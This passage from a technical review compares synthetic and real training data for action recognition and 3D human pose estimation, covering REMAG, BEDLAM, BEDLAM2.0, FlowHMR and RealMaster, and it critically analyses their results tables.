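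Their test sets had only four people and about 100 videos per view, so they ran each experiment three times. For the networks trained on rendered aerial clips, the standard deviation between runs was nearly 7 points. REMAG has longer test videos, but Panev and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a few points in their results could be due to chance.

### Five gestures: captured and estimated motion

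To compare the sources of movement, the team cut all five datasets down to the five gestures and 15 people. They again tested SlowFast on three groups:

| Training data | Ground, groups 1 / 2 / 3 | Ground average | Air, groups 1 / 2 / 3 | Air average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81.9 / 78.7 / 80.4% | 80.3% | 74.2 / 78.9 / 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Blender, captured motion | 72.2 / 66.3 / 69.3% | 69.3% | 65.6 / 66.1 / 65.1% | 65.6% |
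| Blender, estimated motion | 68.1 / 70.8 / 69.7% | 69.5% | 58.4 / 52.7 / 58.8% | 56.6% |
| Neural, captured motion | 73.2 / 65.4 / 64.5% | 67.7% | 65.6 / 59.0 / 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Neural, estimated motion | 70.3 / 65.7 / 67.6% | 67.9% | 57.2 / 58.5 / 57.7% | 57.8% |

In ground-level views, the source of the movement made almost no difference on average, but the results varied between groups. In Blender video, captured motion was 4.1 points ahead in group 1 and 4.5 points behind in group 2, so a result from only three people can easily mislead.

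For aerial views, captured motion raised the average for Blender video by 9.0 points, and all three groups gained between 6 and 13 points. This is the most convincing evidence in REMAG that motion quality matters. With the neural renderer, the average rose by 3.6 points, mostly because of group 1.

Panev and colleagues suggest that a pose estimator working from ordinary video is most accurate for movement across the picture, which is also the movement that a ground camera captures best. If the software misjudges by 10 cm how far a hand reaches towards the camera, the error is almost invisible from the same direction but fully visible from the side. From a drone in front of the person, looking down at 40 degrees, the hand appears displaced by 10 × sin 40°, or about 6 cm. The team didn't test this explanation, but could by adding errors to the captured motion in one direction at a time.

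They conclude that motion quality matters more than rendering quality, and the results for gestures seen from the air support this. Switching from estimated to captured motion raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the two renderers, while switching from the neural renderer to Blender raised it by an average of 1.5 points across the two sources of motion. Blender did better only with captured motion, where it was 4.2 points ahead; with estimated motion it was 1.2 points behind.

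From the ground, the renderer made the larger difference, 1.6 points compared with 0.2 for the source of motion, though both figures are too small to mean much. The same comparison is impossible for the six actions with objects because the team never rendered them with estimated motion. The choice of renderer did matter when those actions were included. On all 11 actions with captured motion, Blender was 5.7 points ahead from the ground and 4.7 from the air.

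Objects may explain part of Blender's lead, since the neural figures' hands may not have lined up with objects rendered for the Blender figures. When the team dropped the actions involving objects, the lead shrank to 1.6 points in video shot from the ground but hardly changed in video shot from the air. This gestures test also had fewer performers.

The four rendered datasets also differ in ways that the two-by-two design doesn't show. According to the supplement, the estimated motion came from VIBE for the Blender clips but from an older program, SPIN, for the neural ones. VIBE starts from SPIN's estimates for single frames and uses the surrounding frames to improve them. Vicon's own program processed the captured motion for the Blender clips, while MoSh processed it for the neural ones. Some of the renderer's apparent effect may therefore come from differences in the motion.

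The results for neural rendering also rest on one program from 2019 and 2020, so REMAG can't show how a current generator would compare with Blender. *Synthetic Human Action Video Data Generation with Pose Transfer* (2025) described methods that generate whole videos as still falling short in quality and usability.

SURREACT's comparison of HMMR with VIBE is a cleaner test of motion quality, because only the source of the movement changed. When Varol and colleagues trained only on rendered clips, switching from HMMR to VIBE raised accuracy by 4.1 points on front views, 3.3 at 45 degrees and 2.6 from the side. Better movement helped most from the front, where REMAG found no benefit. The lack of an effect in REMAG's ground videos may be specific to its gestures or its small test groups.

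Software for estimating motion has improved a lot since VIBE. In *FlowHMR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a system on about 3,000 hours of rendered video and tested it on some 4,200 internet clips. To check whether the recovered movements were physically possible, they had a simulated humanoid copy them. The humanoid succeeded with 82.5% of the movements, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method. Repeating REMAG's comparison with this system in place of VIBE would show how much of the 9-point gap came from VIBE's limits.

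### Fine-tuning on five or ten people

Panev and colleagues also fine-tuned networks trained on rendered clips, using real video of only five or ten people. They used all 11 actions and captured motion. The table gives averages over the three test groups:

| View | People in the real training video | Real only | Neural, then real | Blender, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 5 | 76.0% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
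| Ground | 10 | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Air | 5 | 69.0% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Air | 10 | 73.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |

Pre-training on Blender clips helped in every test group. The gain was largest for aerial video with five people, at 9.3 points, and smallest for ground video with ten people, at 1.2 points. Blender clips also beat neurally rendered clips in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the two were almost equal in the other.

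The network trained on all 21 real people averaged 83.3% from the ground and 79.3% from the air. From the air, the network trained on Blender clips plus five people came within a point of it, and the one trained on Blender clips plus ten people beat it by 1.4 points, leading in all three groups. From the ground, the network trained on Blender clips plus ten people only matched it.

For drone footage, then, rendering could have saved the team from filming more than half of the participants. They didn't report fine-tuning on all 21 people, so it is unclear whether rendered clips would still help with that much real video.

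They also fine-tuned only the networks trained on captured motion, so it is unknown whether captured motion would keep its advantage over estimated motion after fine-tuning. A study of wearable sensors gives a reason to doubt that it would. In *Motion Capture Is Not the Target Domain*, Darwish, Doherty and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated sensor readings, computed either from captured motion or from motion that software had generated from text descriptions. They tested both kinds of network on 18 real sensor datasets and scored them with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections.

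Without fine-tuning, captured motion scored 0.31 and generated motion 0.25 to 0.27. After fine-tuning on ten real examples per action, captured motion scored 0.77 and generated motion 0.76 to 0.77. The evidence is indirect because the study used no video. The study also ran each comparison with a single random seed. Generated motion may also have different faults from motion estimated from video.

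### From the air to the ground, and back

Panev and colleagues also trained SlowFast on one view and tested it on real footage from the other. The rendered clips again used captured motion:

| Training data | Air to ground, 11 actions | Air to ground, 5 gestures | Ground to air, 11 actions | Ground to air, 5 gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 69.8% | 73.7% | 51.0% | 67.3% |
| Blender | 69.9% | 65.3% | 45.4% | 57.1% |
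| Neural renderer | 66.1% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 43.9% |

Networks trained on aerial video handled the change of view better than those trained on ground video, whatever the source of the clips. One likely reason is that the drone circled the performers and filmed them from all sides, while the ground cameras filmed only the front.

In plain accuracy, the results do not support the abstract's further claim that a network trained on Blender's aerial clips is more robust to a change of view than one trained on real clips. The two networks were level on 11 actions, with Blender ahead in one test group and real video in the other two. On the five gestures, real video led by 8.4 points, and by 20 points in group 3.

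The claim holds only if robustness means losing less accuracy. On the real ground footage, training on aerial video instead of ground video lowered the real-video network's accuracy by 13.4 points and the Blender network's by 6.9, but the Blender network started from a lower score.

Two of the experiments, taken together, are useful to a team that needs to recognise actions from a drone but has real video only from the ground. On the real aerial test with 11 actions, SlowFast scored 51.0% after training on real ground video and 68.7% after training on aerial video rendered in Blender, so having the right viewpoint helped more than having real images.

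Kim, Wu and Hodgins (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Strategies for Efficient Cross-Domain Action Recognition*, took this further by using both kinds of video together. They trained SlowFast and a newer network, MViTv2, without any real aerial footage, then tested them on real aerial video of two groups of five people. These are the averages over the two groups:

| Training data | SlowFast | MViTv2 |
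|---|---|---|
| Real ground video | 42.6% | 60.8% |
| Blender aerial video | 52.8% | 61.7% |
| Both, mixed together | 58.6% | 71.4% |
| Real ground video, then Blender aerial | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| Blender aerial video, then real ground | 61.2% | 71.7% |
| Real aerial video, for comparison | 65.8% | 72.7% |

When trained on both kinds of video, MViTv2 came within about a point of its score when trained on real drone footage. Training on the rendered clips first and then the real ones worked better than the reverse order. It was about as accurate as mixing them and took 23 to 37% fewer training steps.

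The results in the table also depend heavily on the network. Blender's aerial clips beat real ground video by 10 points with SlowFast, but by only a point with MViTv2. MViTv2, the newer network, handles a change of view much better, so REMAG's original transfer results partly reflect the weaknesses of SlowFast. Kim and colleagues also caution that the training and test videos had matching backgrounds, lighting and camera set-ups, which probably makes the scores higher than they would be in practice.

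Even MViTv2 loses accuracy when a drone's camera points down more steeply than in its training footage. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on real drone videos of 155 actions, with the camera pointing at most 30 degrees below the horizontal. It scored 66.5% on new videos from the same range of angles, but only 33.9% on videos from above 40 degrees with the same mix of actions. REMAG's drone camera pointed down at 30 to 45 degrees, so its tests barely cover the steeper views. A team could add those views in Blender by moving the virtual camera, but neither study tested whether such clips would restore the lost accuracy.

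## BEDLAM and BEDLAM2.0: training pose estimators without real video

In REMAG, networks trained only on rendered clips were less accurate than those trained on real ones. Rendered video is more likely to compete with real video in 3D pose and shape estimation, because the labels on real images are worse. An annotator can recognise a wave in a real clip but can't measure joint angles from a photograph. Most real training images for this task therefore come with only 2D joint positions, or with a 3D body estimated by software. A network trained on such estimates learns their errors, such as knees that bend too much. Black and colleagues built BEDLAM, released in 2023, to test whether realistic synthetic figures with exact labels could replace real training images.

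### From body shape to finished frame

BEDLAM builds its figures from 271 SMPL-X bodies. Of these, 111 come from AGORA and are nearly all slim, while 160 come from the CAESAR scans and have a body mass index (BMI) above 30. Few bodies therefore have a BMI between 25 and 30, the most common range in the real population. Each figure also gets one of 100 skin textures, which cover seven ethnic groups.

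A professional designer made 111 outfits, including coats, gowns and layered suits with pleats and pockets, each with 5 to 27 colour and pattern variations. The team animated them with the fashion program CLO3D. A cloth simulator treats the garment as a separate mesh. At each small time step, it adds up the forces on each vertex from gravity, the neighbouring cloth and the body underneath, then moves the vertex. A skirt can therefore swing and a jacket can hang away from the waist, which SURREAL's painted clothes cannot do.

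The cloth simulation often failed on large bodies because their arms and legs pass through the torso or each other and trap the cloth. For these figures, the team went back to painting clothes onto the skin.

Some figures also get one of 27 hairstyles built from "hair cards", which are flat strips with hair drawn on them. Most of this hair turned black under ray-traced shadows, so the team switched those shadows off in the panorama scenes.

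The motions come from AMASS. Random sampling would have returned mostly a few common actions, so the team used action labels to balance the selection. They took 64 sequences of each varied action, such as cartwheels or bending, and four of each less varied one, such as listening. This gave 2,311 motions of four to eight seconds.

The team then placed the figure in Unreal Engine, alone or with up to nine others, in front of one of 95 panoramas or in one of eight 3D scenes. The camera usually stood still. The renderer merged seven moments into each frame to create motion blur. The finished set had about 10,000 clips and 380,000 frames. Pose estimators usually work on one person at a time, so the team cut the frames into about a million crops and used 750,000 for training.

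### The same network, trained on real and on rendered images

The main test used CLIFF, a network that takes a crop of one person, along with the crop's position in the full picture, and outputs the numbers that describe a body. The team trained one copy on real images. These came from two multi-camera collections with 3D labels and from everyday photographs with estimated bodies. They trained another copy on the BEDLAM crops and 85,000 crops from AGORA. The table shows errors in millimetres on two sets of real footage, 3DPW and RICH:

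| Training data | 3DPW, MPJPE | 3DPW, PA-MPJPE | RICH, MPJPE | RICH, PA-MPJPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.9 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 55.7 |
| Rendered | 72.0 | 46.6 | 84.5 | 51.2 |
| Real, fine-tuned on 3DPW | 68.8 | 43.6 | 91.6 | 55.7 |
| Rendered, fine-tuned on 3DPW | 66.9 | 43.0 | 84.4 | 50.2 |

On 3DPW, the two copies performed almost equally before fine-tuning. The copy trained on rendered data had 1.9 mm less error on one measure and 0.2 mm more on the other, and the team reports no repeated runs. On RICH, which has more varied camera angles, that copy had a clearer advantage, with 5.5 mm less error. Fine-tuning on 3DPW's own training videos lowered the error on 3DPW by about 5 mm for both copies but hardly changed the results on RICH.

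Real training data can seem more useful than it is when the test footage comes from the same place. On the studio videos of Human3.6M, CLIFF had an error of 62.9 mm when its real training data included footage from that studio and 89.6 mm when it did not. The copy trained on rendered images, also without footage from the studio, had an error of 70.9 mm. On 3DPW, including the Human3.6M videos in the real training data made almost no difference (68.8 mm with them, 68.9 mm without).

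Rendered data also helped the network estimate a person's build, which clothing hides in photographs but which is known exactly for rendered bodies. With both bodies in a neutral pose, the average distance between the estimated and true surfaces fell from 18.4 to 14.2 mm on one real test set and from 27 to 22 mm on another. A different specialist system beat CLIFF on each set, but neither did well on both.

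Exact labels probably explain part of BEDLAM's success. In a separate test on a subset of the data, CLIFF's error on 3DPW was 86.1 mm when training penalised only errors in joint positions, and 76.0 mm when it also penalised errors in the pose and shape parameters. Only a renderer or a good 3D recording can supply the true values of those parameters.

### The real photographs behind the network

Black and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on synthetic data can match or beat the best earlier methods. But the networks had not learned only from synthetic data. Most of CLIFF is a backbone, the part that turns an image into features, and the team had pre-trained it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the joints by hand. They also tried a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, whose labels say nothing about pose, and one with random starting values.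 All the networks in the table below then trained on the same rendered images. The numbers are MPJPE on 3DPW, in millimetres:

| Backbone before training | CLIFF | HMR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.8 | 108.8 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Pre-trained on COCO joints | 73.0 | 79.0 |

Pre-training on COCO lowered CLIFF's error by about 25 mm, or a quarter, while using rendered instead of real images for the main training lowered it by only 2 mm. The supplement gives CLIFF's error when training starts from random weights as 96.5 mm instead of 97.8 mm, a difference too small to affect this comparison.

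Black and colleagues acknowledge this and expect pre-training to become unnecessary as rendering improves. They did not report how well CLIFF performs when trained on real images from random initialization, so it is unclear whether training on rendered data depends more on pre-training than training on real data does.

Their results support the narrower claim that rendered images can replace real images with 3D labels once a network has learned from real photographs with 2D labels. This is still very useful, because 2D labels are much easier to get than 3D ones.

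Real images can have a large advantage for 2D joints, where human labels are good. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) reports a pose score of 0.746 out of 1 after training on real images and 0.449 after training on synthetic ones. Using both raised the score to 0.761, but each figure comes from one training run, so the small gain over real images alone could be chance.

### More frames or better clothes

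The team also trained CLIFF on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of BEDLAM's crops, without AGORA. The errors on 3DPW were 80.8, 79.9, 77.7, 76.3 and 76.1 mm, respectively. Going from half the crops to all of them reduced the error by only 0.2 mm. Adding AGORA's 85,000 crops, which show different figures and scenes, reduced it by another 3.1 mm.

The team drew the 5% sample, 38,000 crops, evenly from the full set, so it probably still included most of the bodies, outfits and motions. The test shows that neighbouring frames repeat one another, but it doesn't show that 38,000 crops from only 5% of the motions would be nearly as good as the full set.

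To measure the value of realistic clothing, the team rendered about 180,000 images three times with identical scenes and movements. In one version, the figures had painted clothes. In the second, the clothes were simulated, and the third added hair. These are the errors on 3DPW, again in millimetres:

| Figures | ImageNet backbone | COCO backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Painted clothes | 116.1 | 80.8 |
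| Simulated clothes | 104.5 | 78.7 |
| Simulated clothes and hair | 101.8 | 77.8 |

Simulated clothes lowered the error by 11.6 mm with the ImageNet backbone but by only 2.1 mm with the COCO one. The COCO backbone's training images already included many dressed people, and the team suggests it had probably learned to cope with clothing and hair. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' improvements to SURREAL's shading helped much less once the network had also trained on real images. Researchers with a good pre-trained backbone can therefore expect little improvement from more realistic clothes, at least on footage like 3DPW. The experiment does not show whether clothes help more in estimating a person's build.

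### What BEDLAM2.0 changed

Tesch and colleagues released BEDLAM2.0 in November 2025, with 27,480 clips, 8 million frames and 74.5 hours of video. The biggest change was to the cameras. In BEDLAM, most lenses had a horizontal field of view of 52 or 65 degrees. With the sensor width the team used, 36 mm, the field of view is

2 × arctan(18 ÷ focal length in mm).

BEDLAM2.0 uses focal lengths from 14 to 400 mm, which give fields of view from about 104 degrees down to 5. In 9% of the videos, the lens zooms in or out during the shot.

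The lens matters because a wide-angle camera must be close to a person to fill the picture, and closeness exaggerates depth. If someone 1.5 metres from the camera stretches a hand 60 cm towards it, the hand looks 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or 1.67, times as large as it would beside the body. From 15 metres away, it looks only 1.04 times as large. A network trained on images from only one kind of lens could misestimate how far the hand is extended in images from another.

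When the camera can move, a person may drift left in the picture because they stepped left or because the camera turned right. To learn to tell these apart, a network needs training videos with a record of both the person's and the camera's movements. The team used a program to generate 86.4% of the camera movements, including pans, orbits, zooms and tracking shots, often with random shake added.

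They captured the other 13.6% from real camera operators. An operator watched a virtual person live on a phone or tablet and walked around as if filming them, while the device recorded its own position. For first-person views, the operator wore an Apple Vision Pro headset. Because the virtual person always stood at the same central point, the team could later rotate the recorded path to view the figure from another side.

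The figures now wear shoes in about 40% of the images, taken from scans of 182 real pairs. The SMPL-X foot has toes, so the team first smoothed it into the shape of a sock, then pushed its surface out to match the shoe and raised the body by the thickness of the sole. All the soles are flat, because high heels would change how a person stands and walks.

Every figure in BEDLAM2.0 now has hair, in one of 40 styles that each contain 50,000 to 100,000 separate strands. Tesch and colleagues didn't train a network on a version of the data without hair, so they can't say whether adding it improves accuracy.

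The number of outfits rose to 187, and the designer made 50 of them in ten sizes from XS to 6XL, so large bodies can wear simulated clothes instead of painted ones. The team still removed the hands during simulation, because hands often sink into the thighs and catch the cloth, and checked the results by eye. Simulating one outfit for one motion took an average of 0.8 hours on 12 processor cores. The 10,592 simulations took about 8,600 hours in all, while rendering the training set took 467 hours on a single graphics card.

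The 4,643 source motions include yoga and conversational gestures. The team retargeted segments of up to 16 seconds to 1,615 body shapes. They did not simulate clothing for the yoga poses, so those figures wear painted-on outfits that resemble tight yoga clothes.

### Three pose estimators, each trained on both datasets

To compare the two datasets, the team trained three recent systems on BEDLAM, on BEDLAM2.0 and on both together. CameraHMR estimates a body from a single image. GVHMR and PromptHMR work on video and also recover the person's path through the world. The table shows MPJPE in millimetres on three sets of real footage. One of these, EMDB, contains videos filmed with a moving camera.

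| System | Training data | 3DPW | EMDB | RICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CameraHMR | BEDLAM | 68.0 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| CameraHMR | BEDLAM2.0 | 64.8 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| CameraHMR | Both | 65.2 | 75.5 | 68.0 |
| GVHMR | BEDLAM | 60.7 | 75.3 | 70.1 |
| GVHMR | BEDLAM2.0 | 58.6 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| GVHMR | Both | 57.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| PromptHMR | BEDLAM | 57.5 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| PromptHMR | BEDLAM2.0 | 57.3 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
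| PromptHMR | Both | 57.6 | 69.2 | 66.2 |

Training on BEDLAM2.0 gave lower errors than training on BEDLAM in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest reduction was 14.1 mm, for CameraHMR on EMDB. The exception was PromptHMR on RICH, where BEDLAM gave an error 6.9 mm lower. Training on both datasets was not reliably better than training on BEDLAM2.0 alone.

MPJPE ignores where the person is, because it lines the two skeletons up at the pelvis first. To test the recovered path, researchers cut the video into pieces of 100 frames, line up the estimate with the truth only at the start of each piece, and measure how far the joints are from their true positions over the whole piece. This error, also in millimetres, grows as the estimated person drifts off course:

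| System | Training data | RICH | EMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVHMR | As published | 126.3 | 276.5 |
| GVHMR | BEDLAM | 140.0 | 284.6 |
| GVHMR | BEDLAM2.0 | 120.6 | 284.4 |
| GVHMR | Both | 121.3 | 273.1 |
| PromptHMR | As published | not reported | 216.5 |
| PromptHMR | BEDLAM | 139.4 | 211.1 |
| PromptHMR | BEDLAM2.0 | 122.4 | 197.7 |
| PromptHMR | Both | 116.6 | 193.7 |

The published versions of the two systems were trained on BEDLAM and real sequences. When trained on BEDLAM and BEDLAM2.0 with no real sequences, both systems beat their published versions wherever a comparison is possible. This is Tesch and colleagues' strongest result in favour of synthetic training data, although GVHMR trained on BEDLAM2.0 alone was 8 mm worse than its published version on EMDB.

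As with CLIFF, "only synthetic" applies here just to the phase in which the systems trained on video. The team don't mention retraining the image networks that supply the features, so those networks may have been trained partly on real photographs.

### Climbing stairs that aren't there

EMDB contains real stair climbing. Some figures in BEDLAM make stair-climbing motions, but the rendered scene has no stairs, so they rise through empty air. Tesch and colleagues left stair climbing and sitting out of BEDLAM2.0 for this reason, but found that the omission reduced accuracy on stairs.

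The likely reason is that the motion in the impossible clips was still accurate. The picture was wrong, but the legs moved as they do on real stairs, and the label included the body's rise. Without such clips, a network is trained mostly on people on level ground and may learn to predict no change in height. After a climb of twenty 17 cm steps, a system that assumes level ground would place the person 3.4 metres too low.

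GVHMR's results on EMDB fit this explanation. Its drift along the whole path, a separate measure, rose from 1.8% when trained on BEDLAM to 2.1% with BEDLAM2.0, then fell to 1.7% with both. PromptHMR's drift was 1.4% in all three cases. PromptHMR uses an estimate of the camera's full movement to place the person in the world, while GVHMR uses only the camera's rotation and has to infer more of the path from the body. The team give no separate scores for the stair videos, so the size of the effect is unknown.

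Adding rendered stairs would presumably give the network both the movement and images that match it. Until a dataset includes them, Tesch and colleagues recommend choosing training data to suit the expected movements, which for stairs means including the older dataset.

### People who touch

The missing stairs are part of a wider limitation, since figures in both datasets touch only the ground. Even that contact can be wrong, for example when the hands land in a cartwheel. The figures' movements are also unrelated to their surroundings and to the other people in the scene. Neither dataset includes children, amputees, people with conditions such as scoliosis, or anyone who moves with an impairment or uses a cane or walker. A hospital that used the trained network to analyse how patients walk would therefore be applying it to people unlike any in these datasets.

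In *CISyn*, Deng, Prospero and Rupprecht (2026) fill one of these gaps, contact between people, without recording anyone. They give two SMPL-X bodies starting poses from AMASS, launch them at each other in a physics simulator and render the collision. The bodies are passive, like crash-test dummies. Each of the 25,000 clips lasts only 0.4 seconds.

Their baseline was trained on BEDLAM, AGORA and real photographs. Adding the collisions lowered its MPJPE on Hi4D from 61.2 to 54.8 mm, but the gains on two other datasets of close contact were under a millimetre. The team then changed the training so that hidden joints counted for less and the network estimated its own uncertainty. With this change, the error fell from the baseline's 61.2 mm to 52.3 mm on Hi4D, and from 47.1 to 44.9 mm and 77.8 to 74.4 mm on the other two datasets.

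Training on the collisions worked better than training on real recordings of people in contact. When Deng and colleagues replaced the collisions with one of three real datasets and tested on the other two, the errors were higher every time, by 0.2 to 5.8 mm. The collisions also gave lower errors than an existing set of natural two-person motions rendered in the same way, by 3.1 mm on Hi4D and about 1 mm on the other sets. The colliding bodies move unnaturally, like thrown dummies, so for this task a wide range of tangled positions seems to matter more than natural movement.

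BEDLAM is one of several data sources here, and other teams use it the same way. *PoseDreamer* (2026), for example, combines it with images from a diffusion model.

### FlowHMR: 3,000 hours of rendered video

FlowHMR, from October 2026, applies the same approach with about 40 times as much video as BEDLAM2.0. Wang and colleagues collected 650 hours of motion from public datasets and animation libraries, discarded sequences with sliding feet or impossible joint speeds, and rendered about 3,000 hours of video in Blender. The figures, lights, ground and camera paths vary at random, and objects often block part of the view.

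FlowHMR also differs from CLIFF in how it arrives at an answer. A network that gives a single estimate tends to average the possibilities. If an arm could be 20 cm in front of the body or 20 cm behind it, the average puts it inside the body. FlowHMR generates one possible motion instead, using a method called flow matching. In training, the software blends random noise with a true motion,

(1 − t) × noise + t × true motion,

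where t lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to recover the true motion from the blend and the video. To analyse a new video, FlowHMR starts from pure noise and moves towards a clean motion in 20 steps.

In a second phase of training, FlowHMR produces eight motions for each video, and a simulated humanoid tries to copy them. Each motion gets two scores, both of the form

score = exp(−average error ÷ 15 cm).

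The error is the distance between the generated motion and the true one for the first score, and between the humanoid and the motion it is copying for the second. An average error of 5 cm gives a score of 0.72, and one of 15 cm gives 0.37. The training then favours motions that score well compared with the others in their group.

Both scores are necessary. When the team used only the humanoid's score, the humanoid successfully copied 99.6% of the motions, but FlowHMR had learned to keep the person in one place, whatever happened in the video.

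On internet videos, the humanoid could copy 82.5% of FlowHMR's motions and 62.8% of GVHMR's, finishing each clip with an average error below about 7.7 cm. FlowHMR had already reached 78.8% before the second phase, so most of its lead came from the rendered videos and the flow-matching design. The same humanoid controller had supplied the training scores, which could have favoured FlowHMR, but FlowHMR also led by 77.7% to 54.2% with a different controller and a model of a real robot.

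Human judges, who did not know which system had produced which motion, preferred FlowHMR to each of four others in 62 to 79% of comparisons. One of the four was the system that Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *DuoMo*, introduced. It first estimates the motion from the camera's point of view, then uses a second model to turn this into a consistent path through the world. FlowHMR's team compared the systems on RICH, with errors in millimetres:

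| System | Error along the path | PA-MPJPE | Humanoid succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVHMR | 133.1 | 40.1 | 28.1% |
| PromptHMR | 115.6 | 41.9 | 35.1% |
| DuoMo | 78.3 | 37.4 | 24.9% |
| FlowHMR | 88.4 | 31.4 | 51.4% |

FlowHMR estimated pose most accurately, but DuoMo was better at locating the person. DuoMo's motions were the hardest for the humanoid to copy, so a motion can be accurate on average and still be physically awkward.

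The team tested the effect of more training data by training one model on 200 hours of the rendered video and another on 3,000 hours. On 300 real studio videos with motion capture labels, the average error in world position, measured after aligning the estimated and true paths, fell from 149.4 to 67.8 mm. Mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) fell from 90.9 to 43.5 mm. Making the network five times larger reduced the error in world position by only another 5 mm.

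These gains are far larger than any BEDLAM showed from extra frames, possibly because the 3,000 hours contained many new motions and camera paths, not just more frames of the same ones. However, the team don't say how they chose the 200 hours. They also tested only two amounts, so we can't tell whether the benefit was levelling off before 3,000 hours.

More data of this kind may not resolve every ambiguity. DuoMo reports that body height remains a large source of error despite the growing amount of synthetic training data, because in a single view a tall person far away can look like a shorter person nearby. The system locates a person much more accurately when the user enters that person's height.

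### Real images in the newest systems

FlowHMR trains without real video, but its input for each frame is a set of features from the image encoder of SAM 3D Body, which stays fixed during training. In *SAM 3D Body*, Yang, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) trained that system on 7 million images, including stock photographs, multi-camera recordings and synthetic images. For the photographs, trained staff corrected the 2D joints by hand, and software then fitted a 3D body to them. FlowHMR thus depends on real images more than CLIFF did, because its encoder had already learned about 3D bodies, while CLIFF's had learned only 2D joints. DuoMo similarly takes its image features from PromptHMR's encoder.

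The other leading system of 2026 trained on rendered people draws on real images in a different way. In *THFM*, Wang, Zanfir and colleagues (2026) retrained a text-to-video model to estimate depth, surface direction, body outlines and joint positions. They used 20,000 short rendered videos of 800 scanned characters, with only 200 motions from the CMU database. They trimmed each video to the length the model accepts, at most 192 frames, so the whole set lasts no more than about 44 hours at 24 frames per second.

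Despite this small dataset, THFM's MPJPE on RICH was 55.0 mm, compared with 66.0 mm for the best earlier system listed. On Human3.6M it reached 38.3 mm, better than systems trained on videos from the same studio. For EMDB, the paper gives 54.6 mm in a table and 68.7 mm in the text, both better than the previous best of 72.6 mm. THFM was trained on videos of one person at a time, but it also worked on groups and on animals, which it can only have learned about from the original video model.

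The team built a second version on a smaller, openly available video model. Its errors were 52 mm on Human3.6M and 71.8 mm on EMDB. With the same rendered data, using the larger model lowered the error on Human3.6M by about 14 mm. Model size may not explain the whole difference, because the larger model also accepted longer and sharper videos.

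## Generative video models as renderers

The datasets behind BEDLAM and FlowHMR came from conventional renderers, which draw the labelled pose exactly but often produce pictures that look computer-made. Generative video models, trained on huge amounts of real footage, can produce video that looks filmed, but they are not guaranteed to draw a body in exactly the requested pose. Like FlowHMR, these models usually turn random noise into their output in steps, guided by a text prompt and any other input.

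Researchers combine generative video models with recorded motion in two ways. They can render the clip as usual and have the video model repaint it, or they can skip that render and give the video model a pose, as a skeleton or body model, with a description or pictures of the person to draw.

### Repainting a finished render

*RealMaster* (Cohen-Bar, Sobol and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to make footage from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* look photographic. Training required pairs of clips with the same movement, one rendered and one photographic, which the team had to make because none existed.

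They took 81-frame clips from SAIL-VOS, a collection recorded in the game, and had an image editor repaint the first and last frames. A video model called VACE then filled in the frames between. It received the two repainted frames, which set the look, and an edge map of every original frame, a line drawing showing where the outlines should be. The team compared faces before and after with ArcFace, a face recognition network, and dropped clips in which the faces no longer matched. This left 1,216 of the 3,050 clips.

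The team used these pairs to fine-tune another video model, Wan2.2, by training a small set of added weights. The model receives the rendered clip alongside a noisy version of the photographic one and learns to remove the noise. Matching places in the two clips carry the same position code, which helps the model put hands where the render has them. After training, it takes only the rendered clip as input. It can also handle objects that first appear mid-clip, such as gloves, which the two repainted frames could not show.

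RealMaster relies on training to preserve geometry and movement. It has no step that computes joint positions or rejects a frame in which an arm no longer matches its position in the input video.

### What the RealMaster tests measured

The team compared RealMaster with three video editors on 100 other clips from the game:

| System | Face similarity (higher is better) | Change in image features (lower is better) | Realism of the frame alone | Realism and faithfulness to the render |
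|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editto | 0.204 | 41.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Runway Aleph | 0.300 | 38.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| LucyEdit | 0.375 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| RealMaster | 0.473 | 30.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

The face scores come from ArcFace, and the image features come from DINO, a general image network. GPT-4o gave the last two scores, each out of 10. In a separate study, 45 participants preferred RealMaster's output to a competing method's in 89% of comparisons for faithfulness and 73% for realism.

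RealMaster preserved the original scene better than its rivals, but its lead in realism was small when GPT-4o was given only the edited frame. None of the metrics measures joint positions. A face can match perfectly while a hand is in the wrong place, and DINO features may change little when a hand moves by a few centimetres. Running the same 2D pose estimator on each clip before and after repainting would have tested this more directly. Cohen-Bar and colleagues didn't train a pose estimator or action recogniser on the output, so the value of the repainted clips as training data is unknown.

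RealMaster leaves stiff movement uncorrected because both clips in every training pair move in the same way. The model learns to change materials, skin and light while copying the movement, so a stiff walk in the game is still stiff in the photorealistic video. Cohen-Bar and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could correct the movement. However, correcting it would harm training data with pose labels, because the labels would still describe the stiff walk, so it is safer to start with better motion capture.

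RealMaster also barely changes small, distant figures, which are common in drone footage, and it produces visible faults when people or cameras move fast. The RealMaster paper attributes these faults to the underlying video model. The game footage may also have contributed, because it had only eight different frames per second, each shown twice. At that rate, a hand moving at 3 metres per second moves 37.5 cm between new frames.

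### Drawing a new person from the pose alone

*Synthetic Human Action Video Data Generation with Pose Transfer* uses the second approach, in which new people re-enact real clips. The team paid volunteers to film themselves turning slowly on the spot, and accepted 100 of 188 recordings. From each recording, a program called ExAvatar builds an avatar out of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which are attached to an SMPL-X body and move with it when it changes pose.

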